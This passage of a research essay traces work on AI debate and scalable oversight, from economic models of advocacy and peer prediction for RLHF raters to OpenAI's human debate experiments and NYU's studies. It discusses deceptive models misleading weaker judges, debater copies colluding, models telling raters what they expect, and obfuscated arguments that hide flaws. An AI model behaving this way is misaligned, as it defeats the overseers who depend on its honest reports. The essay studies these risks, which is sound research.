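| One debater argues, then the other replies | 3 |

The number of mistakes depends heavily on the details of the rules. If the listener believes a lone speaker who can produce any two favourable facts, there are ten mistakes. To reduce that to four, the listener has to require that both facts come from the first three or both from the last two.

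Under the best rule for a debate in which the two sides take turns, whether a reply succeeds depends on the argument it answers. If the first debater cites fact 1, for example, the second wins only by citing fact 2. The first debater can therefore be sure of winning with fact 1 only if fact 2 is also favourable, so the listener learns about both facts from one argument and the reply to it. A listener who just counted arguments would find this rule absurd, since all five facts are independent and carry equal weight.

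Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already judge arguments a little like this. They asked 58 students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing about which of two television channels was better. The opponent had just cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could reply with an equally good report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the better reply, although the day made no difference to the evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein didn't offer a general theory of debate, and the students' answers don't show that ordinary judges use anything like the best rule.

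In one respect, their model fits OpenAI's first debate experiment, which used handwritten digits, better than it fits debates in ordinary language, because the debaters in that experiment could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any.

### Where AI systems break the assumptions

In all three models of advocacy, the judge can rely on whatever evidence an advocate presents, but a language model can write any sentence, including a false statement about its own calculations. Beniers and colleagues summarise a classic 1982 result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel on unverifiable talk, which is that communication improves as the interests of speaker and listener become more alike. Opposed debaters who can say anything would therefore convey little. Debate can work only if disputes come down to points that the judge can check, as the economic models assume.

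They also assume that the judge understands the evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener sees at once which outcome a fact supports. A person judging two AI systems' arguments about a new drug might not, and even a well-designed rule for weighing arguments doesn't help a judge who misreads them.

Collusion is harder to dismiss for AI systems than for lawyers, because two AI debaters may be copies of the same model and so can act alike without communicating. Aköz and Samsonov (2025, *Journal of Economic Theory*) study informed parties who bargain over what a decision-maker will learn. If the bargaining fails, the decision-maker may learn nothing, something or everything, depending on the setting. For example, opposition parties that can't unite against a government may attack each other and tell voters more. Rewarding only one debater in each debate gives the debaters opposing incentives,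 but training may not instil exactly the interests that the reward implies.

The weak point of peer prediction is its assumption of a shared prior. Human raters differ in background and experience, and models learn from different data. A rater who thinks the organiser has the wrong expectations may be able to earn more by distorting a report to correct for them. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters state their own prior beliefs separately, preferably before they see the product.

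They couldn't solve the case of a rater who has an opinion and also knows something about what the next rater will think. No scoring formula can fully separate the two. They compare this rater to the employees in the economist Canice Prendergast's model of "Yes Men", who partly report what they expect the boss to believe. An AI system that can predict its human raters well is in a similar position.

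### Paying the people who compare AI answers

Until recently these ideas had little influence on how developers collected human feedback. In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) urged researchers to use them, but offered only preliminary ideas of how to do so. (Rules are incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice.) *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists peer prediction and the truth serum as methods that apply to RLHF, since the payment rule affects which preferences a developer observes and how much it must pay for truthful ones.

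*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the rating of AI answers as a problem of moral hazard, in which one side has to make an effort that the other can't see. Without monitoring, raters will save effort by answering at random. In older labelling work, such as saying whether a photograph shows a cat, an employer could catch them by checking the labels. But when raters compare two chatbot answers, there is often no true label, because people can reasonably prefer different ones. The employer also learns little about any one rater from the quality of the finished model, which becomes known late and reflects everybody's ratings.

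One practical response is to include a few questions whose answers can be checked. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 people recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific each completed nine tasks. Two were "golden" questions, whose answers the researchers thought they knew, and raters earned a bonus only if they got both right. A rater who tossed a coin would still earn the bonus a quarter of the time, so two questions are weak evidence about any one person.

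The source of the answers is a bigger problem. The researchers used comparisons on which an existing reward model gave the preferred answer a probability of at least 99.99%, so the bonus in effect rewarded raters for agreeing with that model on the easiest cases. This may well catch raters who aren't reading, but it can't show whether careful raters are right about hard cases. If the model scores longer answers higher, a rater might also pass by choosing the longer answer.

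*Users as Annotators* (2025) applies a similar idea to a chatbot's ordinary users, whom the developer neither pays nor trains. The user sees answers from two models, one of them known to be better overall, and the developer gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model. The developer doesn't need to know the right answer to any question, but someone has to establish by other means which model is better. Users with unusual but sincere tastes might lose influence.

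Some raters make an effort but want to push the model towards their own views. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the way standard RLHF combines preferences can reward exaggeration, as some voting rules do. Other researchers have designed payments to counter this, but the paper considers payments often impractical and changes the training method instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that a method that gives raters less reason to lie may also produce a worse model.

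Two decades after the first peer-prediction paper, researchers were still working out what its counterpart for RLHF should guarantee. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), tried to deal with laziness and dishonesty together. They model the developer as a principal and the raters as agents who choose how hard to work and whether to tell the truth. They make the same assumptions about preferences as developers do when training a reward model. They argue that a good payment scheme should meet three conditions, which they call uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility and effort competitiveness. The first seems aimed at raters who always say "high", and the second is a form of the requirement that honesty be a rater's best choice when the other raters are honest. They proposed a scheme called Acyclic Peer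 Agreement, but at that stage only hoped to prove that it met all three conditions.

### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to the models themselves. Several models answer the same question. Another model, which they call the expert although it may be much weaker, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after seeing another participant's answer. The participant whose answer helped earns the improvement:

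score = ln P(other's answer | your answer) − ln P(other's answer)

The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, then adds up the scores. Qiu and colleagues reason that a well-informed answer helps predict a less informed one more than the other way round. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess the mistakes others will make.

They tested the method on questions from 85 subject areas, using models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers, a rough measure of its size). In one experiment, they took a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive. They scored answers written by models, then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters and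 no special training. Training on an ordinary AI judge's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

In the evaluations, an ordinary AI judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Surprisingly, peer prediction resisted deception better as the size gap between the participants and the expert grew, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger. If this holds more widely, weak systems could check strong ones, which would be very good news for scalable oversight. Peer prediction may resist deception better because the expert only has to estimate whether one answer makes another more likely, whereas a weak judge has to decide whether an argument is right and can be misled by a clever one.

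Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when everyone shares the same prior, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. The pair who always say "high" therefore gain nothing by colluding, provided the expert adapts. An expert who has learned to expect "high" every time will predict it with certainty before seeing any answer, so the answers can't improve the prediction and each rater scores zero. Honest raters in the earlier example would average about +0.07. But if the expert still expects half the answers to be "low", the colluding raters would score about +0.31 each. The small expert in the training experiment was not trained, so it couldn't adapt in this way. The models also had little chance to discover collusion, because the training used a fixed set of answers. Training models on this score over many rounds would be a much harder test.

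A second theorem doesn't assume a shared prior. It requires many participants and experts whose beliefs come from the same population and don't differ too much. With high probability, a participant can then gain at most a small amount by lying. The number of people needed depends on how much beliefs vary and on how many answers are possible. For example, a question with four possible answers needs about 720 participants and as many experts if the two measures of variation add up to 1, the tolerated gain from lying is 0.1, and the guarantee may fail 5% of the time. Free text of up to about 1,000 characters needs roughly 800,000 of each. Smaller numbers may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why the method worked in experiments with a handful of models.

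The experiments also measured truthfulness on questions with known answers. This was the only way to test whether the method worked, but it does not show what happens when nearly all the models share a mistake. Models trained on much the same text may predict each other's errors very well. Peer prediction would then reward the shared error, just as it would reward human raters who all favoured longer answers.

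### How far the 2019 reply was right

Miller and colleagues had a positive result for situations without ground truth, so the replier was wrong that economists had only negative ones. A search for work on honest feedback would probably have turned up their paper.

The replier was closer to the truth in doubting that much of this work would help Ought. Peer prediction gives people a reason to report what they have noticed and to try to notice more. Ought's judges mostly went wrong by overlooking gaps in an argument, and it isn't clear that better pay would have helped them. Ought also couldn't simply have scored its two experts against each other, because one of them was paid to lie. In the example with 80% accurate raters, someone whose partner always reports the opposite of what the partner believes earns −0.90 for honesty and −0.63 for lying, so the method would have given the honest expert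 a reason to lie.

The replier gave three conditions for a working institution, and peer prediction suggests a fourth. There must be a group of informed people with partly independent knowledge, and enough of them must be honest. Diners at a restaurant may meet this condition. For an AI system that knows more than any person, the peers would have to be other AI systems, and whether those are independent and honest is part of what a developer is trying to establish.

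The replier's concession has held up best. Economists did have things to say about cases where checking is possible but takes a lot of work, as it did in Ought's experiments. Ought could have learned that taking turns can work better than speaking at the same time, and that a judge should ask why an advocate hasn't produced an obvious piece of evidence. A conversation with an economist who knew this work would have been enough to learn both, without a new theory or a joint research project.

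## OpenAI's call for social scientists and its debate experiments, 2018–2020

Economists could have helped Ought with its rules, but its judges' mistakes were closer to what psychologists study. In February 2019, a month before Ought switched to factored evaluation, Irving and Askell of OpenAI publicly asked psychologists and other social scientists for help with this kind of problem. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), they argued that nobody knew whether people would judge well enough for methods such as debate to work, and that most AI safety researchers weren't qualified to find out.

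### Why people should play the AI's part

*AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) begins its argument with the fact that methods such as RLHF depend on people's answers. If people always answered accurately, the remaining difficulties would all be in machine learning. But people lack knowledge and time, and their biases make their answers depend on how a question is worded. OpenAI's announcement of the essay gives the example that people may judge an action more or less harshly depending on whether the question contains the word "morally".

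Irving and Askell suspected that debate would amplify a judge's existing tendencies. It would make judges fairer if they give up a bias when someone points it out, but more biased if they like hearing it confirmed, because debaters trained to win would learn to confirm it. There might therefore be a threshold of ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition, and didn't know which side of the threshold most people fall on.

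In 2019, language models were too weak to hold a real debate, and safety researchers mostly tested their methods on video games, simulated robots and other simple tasks. These tests could miss flaws in human judgement that might appear only when people discuss a difficult moral or political question in ordinary language. Irving and Askell therefore proposed experiments without AI, in which two people would play the debaters and a third would judge. Researchers who study how people use computers run similar "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person plays the machine, although here the participants would know. The proposed experiments would require no machine learning, but they would require someone who knows how to design experiments on people.

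### What a useful experiment requires

The question for each experiment was whether the winning strategy, for a given task and judge, is an honest one. It isn't enough for honest debaters to beat liars picked at random, since liars might start to win with practice. Irving and Askell listed nine things to look for in a task, the last two of them desirable rather than essential:

- The experimenters know the true answer.
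- The false answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't know the true one in advance.
- The debaters know more than the judge.
- A complete proof of the answer wouldn't fit within the length of the debate.
- The judge can check some of the facts.
- Nothing apart from the arguments, such as a tone of voice or a long pause, gives the liar away.
- There are enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically significant results.
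- The task tests a known bias.
- The task resembles the work people will want AI systems to do.

Meeting all of these requirements at once is hard. A question whose answer experts agree on may be too easy, and a harder one may have no agreed answer. Experts can debate realistic questions, but they are expensive and hard to find in large numbers. Experts outside law, politics and philosophy may also have little practice at building a misleading case.

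Irving and Askell had tried two kinds of task informally. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, a single pixel chosen by each debater. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. This task provides unlimited questions with known answers, but it is unrealistic, and a judge can easily spoil it by asking both debaters to name as many details as they can in 15 seconds. A human liar will struggle to do this but an AI system might not, so the honest debater's success could be due only to the use of human debaters.

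The other task was a debate between experts in front of a layperson. In an early debate about theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was present throughout believed the liar. Irving explained in a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, that he had been the honest debater and had never realised that the judge misunderstood the question. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions at any time. The liar claimed that quantum computers could quickly solve a notoriously hard class of logic problems, and invented an algorithm. The honest debater kept asking for details until the algorithm broke a basic rule of quantum mechanics, that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one. The judge could read this rule in a sentence from Wikipedia. Every judge who read the transcript identified the liar. The debaters were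 OpenAI staff, and Irving and Askell offered the transcript as an illustration, not as data.

Questions about values are harder to score, because often nobody knows the right answer. Irving and Askell suggested using cases where part of the answer is clear. In a field experiment, employers were more likely to respond to a résumé with a white-sounding name than to the same résumé with a Black-sounding one. Researchers could hold debates about such pairs of résumés. They wouldn't know whether an applicant deserved an interview, but they would know that the name shouldn't affect the verdict.

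### The questions and the worries

Most of the essay's questions for social scientists concerned the judge. Irving and Askell asked how well untrained people judge debates, whether training or working in teams helps, and whether good judges can be identified without knowing the right answers. They also asked which kinds of question people answer best, and whether restricting how debaters argue would help, for example by allowing only calm, factual statements. Perhaps the most important question was whether people who judge well on one subject also judge well on others. Developers would eventually rely on these judges for questions whose answers nobody could check, so they would have to assume that the skill carries over.

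Irving and Askell drew some encouragement from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that certain amateurs, the "superforecasters", predict world events better than many professionals. The superforecasters' skill lasted for years and improved with practice and teamwork, and the two hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They also pointed out that a developer has more freedom than a psychologist studying everyday life. The developer can train the judges, dismiss the bad ones, and stop an AI system from answering questions that people judge badly. It could be enough for an experiment to show that one form of debate is reliably better than another, even if it didn't prove that debate works, because such a comparison is more likely to hold for future AI systems than an absolute measure of accuracy.

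Irving and Askell worried most that an experiment would make a method look sound when it doesn't work. People may lie badly, from reluctance or lack of practice, and make honesty look stronger than it is. To measure the judges properly, experimenters must first train good debaters, and may have to do so again whenever they change the task. Even then, the results might not apply to debates between AI systems. Irving and Askell also couldn't rule out that aligning a very capable system would take tens of millions of short interactions involving tens of thousands of people, with many social scientists to get the best out of them.

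### The workshop and the hiring plan

Before publishing, OpenAI researchers helped organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati led it, and OpenAI reported that the group was still meeting regularly. Irving and Askell also talked to several other social scientists, including Tetlock. OpenAI planned to run the research itself and hire social scientists to work on it full time, and its announcement didn't mention a joint study.

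OpenAI needed the help. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute a few weeks later, Irving said that nobody involved in the project had any experience of running human experiments of this kind. Irving and Askell admitted that they couldn't specify all the experiments they needed, and that the only solution was to talk to more people with different backgrounds. Conversation was therefore a sensible way to begin, because a contract or a grant would have required OpenAI to know what it wanted to ask.

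### From crowd workers to a 90% target

By the second half of 2019, OpenAI's Reflection-Humans team was running debates between people. Its main researchers were Elizabeth (Beth) Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving, and contractors took part as debaters. In their account of the work, Barnes and colleagues don't mention whether anyone had joined through the call for social scientists.

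The team took most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good understanding of physics but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing, but many people get this wrong. Good questions were hard to find. For one about the strange behaviour of slinkies, the team could see what happens in videos but couldn't find a convincing explanation of why. With several others, somebody preparing the dishonest case noticed that the question was vague and that the "wrong" answer was quite reasonable.

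At first the team planned something like a conventional psychology experiment. The debaters would take turns writing up to 350 characters each, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, would read the transcripts and pick an answer. The team would then compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines: how often judges were right before reading anything, and how often they were right after reading a single explanation, which might support the correct or the incorrect answer. The second baseline is harder to beat because the explanation gives the judge some information. It resembles consultancy, the comparison that researchers used in later studies of debate.

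Barnes and colleagues gave up this plan partly because the workers hurried through the tasks, and partly because the team thought judges might need to question the debaters. It brought in very smart, motivated judges who could do so and who spent about an hour on a debate, but they still couldn't reliably find the right answer. The dishonest debater often managed to change the subject, even though an honest debater can in theory always direct attention to the flaw in a false argument.

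The team now doubted that a statistical advantage over a baseline would be enough. It wanted honest debaters to have a clear and systematic advantage, and set a target of judges picking the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. It also wanted everyone involved to see that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. The existing rules fell so far short that the team could tell without collecting hundreds of judgements, so it worked mostly with its own debaters and judges. They ran some debates, worked out how the dishonest debater had won, changed the rules and tried again. If a set of rules held up, the team planned to test it with harder questions and outside opponents, and perhaps offer a bounty for breaking it.

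### Pinning down a dishonest debater

Evasion was the first serious problem. When an honest debater asked an awkward question, the liar could ignore it, pretend not to understand it or reply with another question. The judge soon lost track of which objections had been answered. The team responded by giving debates a fixed structure. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims, and each could object to the other's claims. If a debater disputed an objection, the next round covered only that objection. This continued until the disagreement was narrow enough for the judge to settle, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

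Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with another dispute about counting primes. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. In the next round, the debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The debater might support this by saying that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10.

But the structure made another problem, ambiguity, worse. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, there are two primes in the range, 5 and 7, but the liar has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't include 5, there is only one. The liar can therefore defend the count with one meaning and the addition with the other. In the physics debates, the ambiguous phrases were much less obvious. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The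 remaining ice does displace more than it did before, but whether the water spills depends on the total displacement of the ice and air together, which doesn't increase. This is hard to explain to a layperson in 250 characters, and a judge who simply punished vagueness would also punish honest debaters, who can't define everything either.

The solution was cross-examination. A developer can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant by "the iceberg". The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If it answers consistently when asked repeatedly, the honest debater attacks whichever step that meaning makes false. If its answers differ, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

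Barnes described how the idea of cross-examination arose in an interview on AXRP (2021). She had wanted debaters to commit in advance to every claim they might need, but there were far too many possible claims. Christiano discussed this with Chelsea Voss, who had done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and Voss suggested asking a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge. In theory, cross-examination extends the reach of debate from PSPACE to a class of problems called NEXP, which researchers believe to be much larger. It is hard to test on people because they can't be copied. When an answer surprised their opponent, the team's debaters went back and replayed the debate. The team also devised a version in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate would answer the question.

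Statements of probability needed a different fix. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. If the debater closer to the truth wins, the liar wins 98% of the time. The team switched to a proper scoring rule, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had used to reward honest opinions. Under the logarithmic version, the honest debater scores about −0.10 on average and the liar about −0.18, because the liar is penalised heavily when the claim is false.

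The team made several smaller changes as well, which Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed in December 2020:

| Problem | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| The liar's claims are all true but give a misleading impression | The debaters can also argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| The liar keeps returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | A debater has to give up a small part of its score to choose the next topic |
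| It is unclear whether a loosely worded claim counts as true | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
| The debaters disagree about what the puzzle means | Somebody who hasn't seen the debate decides |

Debaters have to put up a stake to choose the topic, much as in a bet. Honest debaters who know where the flaw is get their stake back when they expose it, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing the stake because there is no flaw to find.

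Judges recruited through another site, Positly, often judged carelessly or reasoned badly. The team began to screen them, accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would be attentive but would still find the puzzles difficult.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The team couldn't fix the last problem by changing the rules. An early case arose when Barnes argued both sides of a puzzle about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was confident that, without friction, they must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But when she used a standard principle about pressure in moving fluids to argue dishonestly that one pipe squirts further, she couldn't rebut the argument as the honest debater. She was fairly sure it was wrong but couldn't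 locate the error.

Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but it is so long, and has so few false steps, that neither can find them. They gave a simplified example about RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. Nobody knew the primes in 2020, although there are quick tests which show that the number isn't itself prime. Suppose the question is whether it has any prime factors (other than itself). The honest debater says yes, gives the result of such a test and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and makes two claims:

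1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to find the factors by narrowing down the range, which nobody knows how to do. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake somewhere, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

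Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest proof is fairly short and the judge might see that a mistake in it should be easy to find. They also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The liar picks a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F", which together would prove F. The first assertion is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, but neither debater knows which is wrong. The liar then defends each assertion in the same way, producing four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an honest debater who has to guess at every step has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the false one.

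Honest arguments can be long, so the judge can't simply distrust long ones. When the team began writing out honest arguments for two of its physics puzzles, each reached around 30 steps before it was half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. Experts may sense that an opponent's approach is needlessly messy, but that sense comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to justify step by step to a layperson.

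This undermined much of the theoretical case for debate. The earlier proofs assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find a flaw. According to Barnes and Christiano, if debaters can do only a realistic amount of computation, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could have written out in full for somebody to check. Debate had been attractive because it was expected to let judges go much further than that.

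Irving and others had raised the general difficulty several years earlier, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes how a liar can stall with plausible arguments that take a long time to refute, until the judge runs out of patience. Barnes and Christiano added that people can often construct such arguments in ordinary debates. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied.

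The evidence for this was informal. On AXRP, Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the team's work, and that the team hadn't robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. The researchers had written several of these arguments, read them over and found them convincing. When a reader of *Debate update* asked if they had tested whether other experts could find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically", though they said they would be excited to see somebody do it.

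By then Barnes and Christiano were more interested in the patterns that a model learns from its training data but can't justify step by step. They were considering ways to make sure that a model applies such patterns correctly to new cases, and thought that theory or machine-learning experiments would probably suit this work better than human experiments. Barnes had stopped working on debate by April 2021.

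*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to give the right result. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed new rules under which, in theory, an honest debater needs roughly as much computing power as a dishonest one, provided that certain assumptions about the argument's stability hold. Irving had by then become chief scientist at AISI, which later revived much of the 2019 agenda for social scientists. He has since moved to Resolution, a new alignment organisation.

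### What academic methods would have added

The 2019 work lacked most of what a psychology journal would expect. Barnes and colleagues reported no accuracy figures for the different sets of rules, so outsiders can't tell how much structure or cross-examination helped. The people who judged whether a rule worked had often designed it and debated under it. Some numbers would have been useful even to the team. If judges get 18 out of 20 debates right, their measured accuracy is 90%, but their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Without a baseline, 90% might mean only that the questions were easy or the dishonest debaters unskilled.

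The target could also have led the team to overlook a success. If judges chose correctly 50% of the time on their own and 75% of the time after a debate, the team would have counted the result as a failure, even though it would be a large improvement and well worth having if developers had nothing better. Irving and Askell had argued that comparisons between forms of debate were more likely than absolute results to hold for future AI systems. Within a year the team, which included Irving, had replaced comparisons with an absolute target. It had a good reason, because training could lead an AI debater to whatever strategy beats the judge, and a modest average advantage among human debaters gives little protection against that. But the team could have used the target to decide when to stop and still run occasional comparisons to measure progress.

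Comparing sets of debate rules properly would have been slow. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 70%, an experimenter needs about 360 independent judgements under each set of rules, and more if several judges read the same debate. The team was changing its rules constantly, and most of the early versions had faults that were obvious after a few debates, so measuring them this precisely would have been a waste. This gave the team, like Ought, a reason to put off a joint study with a university.

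OpenAI's team had trouble with careless crowd workers and with judges who misunderstood the question. Both problems are familiar in experimental psychology, where tests of attention and comprehension are standard remedies. The team arrived at similar remedies by trial and error, which cost much more than a psychologist's advice would have. It worked mainly on the rules of debate and left most of the questions in "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" unanswered. It hardly studied whether training or teamwork improves judges, or whether good judgement carries over from one subject to another. Universities and AI companies ran more debates with human judges in later years.

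A formal study would have been most useful for testing the claim about obfuscated arguments. Researchers could have given physicists a mixture of honest and obfuscated arguments, asked them to find the false step, and measured how often they succeeded and how long they took. By late 2020 the arguments existed and the question was precise, so the usual objection about unstable designs no longer applied. If the physicists had failed, that would have been much stronger evidence for the claim than the team's own impression. If they had succeeded, debate might have looked more promising, though AI systems could still turn out to be better than people at hiding flaws.

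### How many social scientists?

The essay's title became a slogan among people who wanted to work on AI safety. Around 2022 Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, objected to this in a post on an effective altruism forum, *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*. Gates liked the essay but thought people read far too much into it. Gates estimated that the kind of work it described provided perhaps zero to two jobs a year, for top researchers with roughly a PhD in quantitative cognitive science or neuroscience who could program, run experiments on people and work comfortably with machine-learning researchers. An economist with a master's degree and no programming experience, for example, would not qualify.

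Gates had run an experiment with thousands of participants, worked with computer scientists at Berkeley and spent years looking for a role of this kind. DeepMind was filling only one position. One applicant told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms but not research on human subjects. If that was typical, DeepMind was selecting first for skills that most social scientists don't have. Gates advised most social scientists who cared about AI safety to retrain for technical research or to consider policy, operations or recruiting other people to the field.

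Several readers disagreed. One said that the post "conflates job security with true demand", since the field might need a hundred social scientists even if nobody was yet paying for them. Gates called this criticism a favourite. Another reader guessed that AI safety could absorb 5,000 or more social scientists over the next 30 years, in universities, governments and companies. A third, who had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government, had found the sociologists on those teams "massively useful" but made no claim about technical research.

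Gates was probably right about the jobs, and the replies mostly concern other kinds of work. The figure of 5,000 was an intuition, and it included people who would study policymakers or advise organisations as well as those who would run debate experiments. The point about demand is stronger. Irving and Askell expected to need many social scientists if learning from human answers reached a very large scale, and a few openings at two or three companies don't show that the need was small. Counting jobs also leaves out academics who stay at a university, whom Irving and Askell had also invited to talk and collaborate.

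Publications also indicate how much computer scientists work with other disciplines. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) analysed 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024, taken from a public repository that technical researchers use. They classified each author by the subjects of their earlier publications, counting someone as purely a computer scientist or engineer if at least 90% of those publications were in that area. They then trained a program on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise statements about ethical values or social problems, and applied it to the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions.

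Teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, devoted 20.9% of their sentences to such matters, compared with 7.8% for teams made up only of computer scientists. But the computer scientists' share of all these sentences rose over the decade, while that of the teams with social scientists collapsed:

| Type of team | Share of all societal sentences, 2014 | Share of all societal sentences, 2024 |
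|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists only | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| With social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists | 25.7% | 3.8% |

The proportion of papers written by computer scientists alone hardly changed, so writing more of the papers doesn't explain the rise in their share. Markus and colleagues suggest that requirements to discuss social impact, a general move towards practical applications, and the growth of computational social science may all have contributed.

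These figures are only loosely related to human feedback and evaluation. The program counted hate speech, health care and climate change as societal topics along with safety and fairness, and a single sentence about an application could qualify. The data also lacked abstracts for 86% of the papers and conclusions for 35%. Markus and colleagues did not test whether papers without social scientists were worse. Their method may also miss some of the people OpenAI wanted to hire, because a psychologist who publishes at an AI company for long enough will eventually count as a computer scientist.

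## Universities and AI laboratories test debate with human judges

OpenAI's team published no accuracy figures for its debates, so by 2021 nobody knew whether debate helped judges, or by how much. Samuel Bowman and colleagues at New York University (NYU), with a co-author at Stony Brook University, began to measure this in 2022 and at first found no benefit.

### Written arguments, 2022

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and wrote short arguments for one of the answers, each with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for. The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who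 had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it. In some tasks they saw only the story, in others the story and the quotations, and in others the arguments as well.

The workers did best with the quotations alone and worst with only the story. Pointing people to the relevant passages evidently helped, but arguments about those passages added nothing. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, which was reasonable, since half supported wrong answers. Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Samsung, Apple and the US National Science Foundation funded the work.

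The arguments in this study didn't respond to each other, and a debate might need rebuttals to work. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired ten writers to produce counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each decision. They also chose the judges more carefully, keeping the better half of a group of 32. These judges were right 72.2% of the time after reading the arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% of the time with just the story and the quotations. The difference is small enough to be chance. When the researchers changed the scoring so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments still had no effect.

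Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported a more encouraging result the same year in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering hard questions did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than people with no help. The study didn't test debate, because nobody argued against the assistant, but it meant that any later study of debate would have to show an advantage over an ordinary conversation with one adviser.

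### The hidden-passage task

NYU's next study made that comparison, and also stopped the judge from seeing the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took questions that most people got wrong after skimming a story for 45 seconds and that everybody got right after reading it properly. A debate went like this:

1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, and gives a probability for each. The story is fiction and the judge hasn't read it, so these are nearly always close to 50%.
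2. Two debaters who have read the story receive one answer each at random. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. A statement can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlights genuine quotations, so a debater can misinterpret the story but can't make up a passage.
4. The judge comments or asks questions and gives new probabilities, which the debaters can see.
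5. The judge either stops or pays a small penalty for another round, in which the debaters reply in turn.

The judge's score was a proper scoring rule:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

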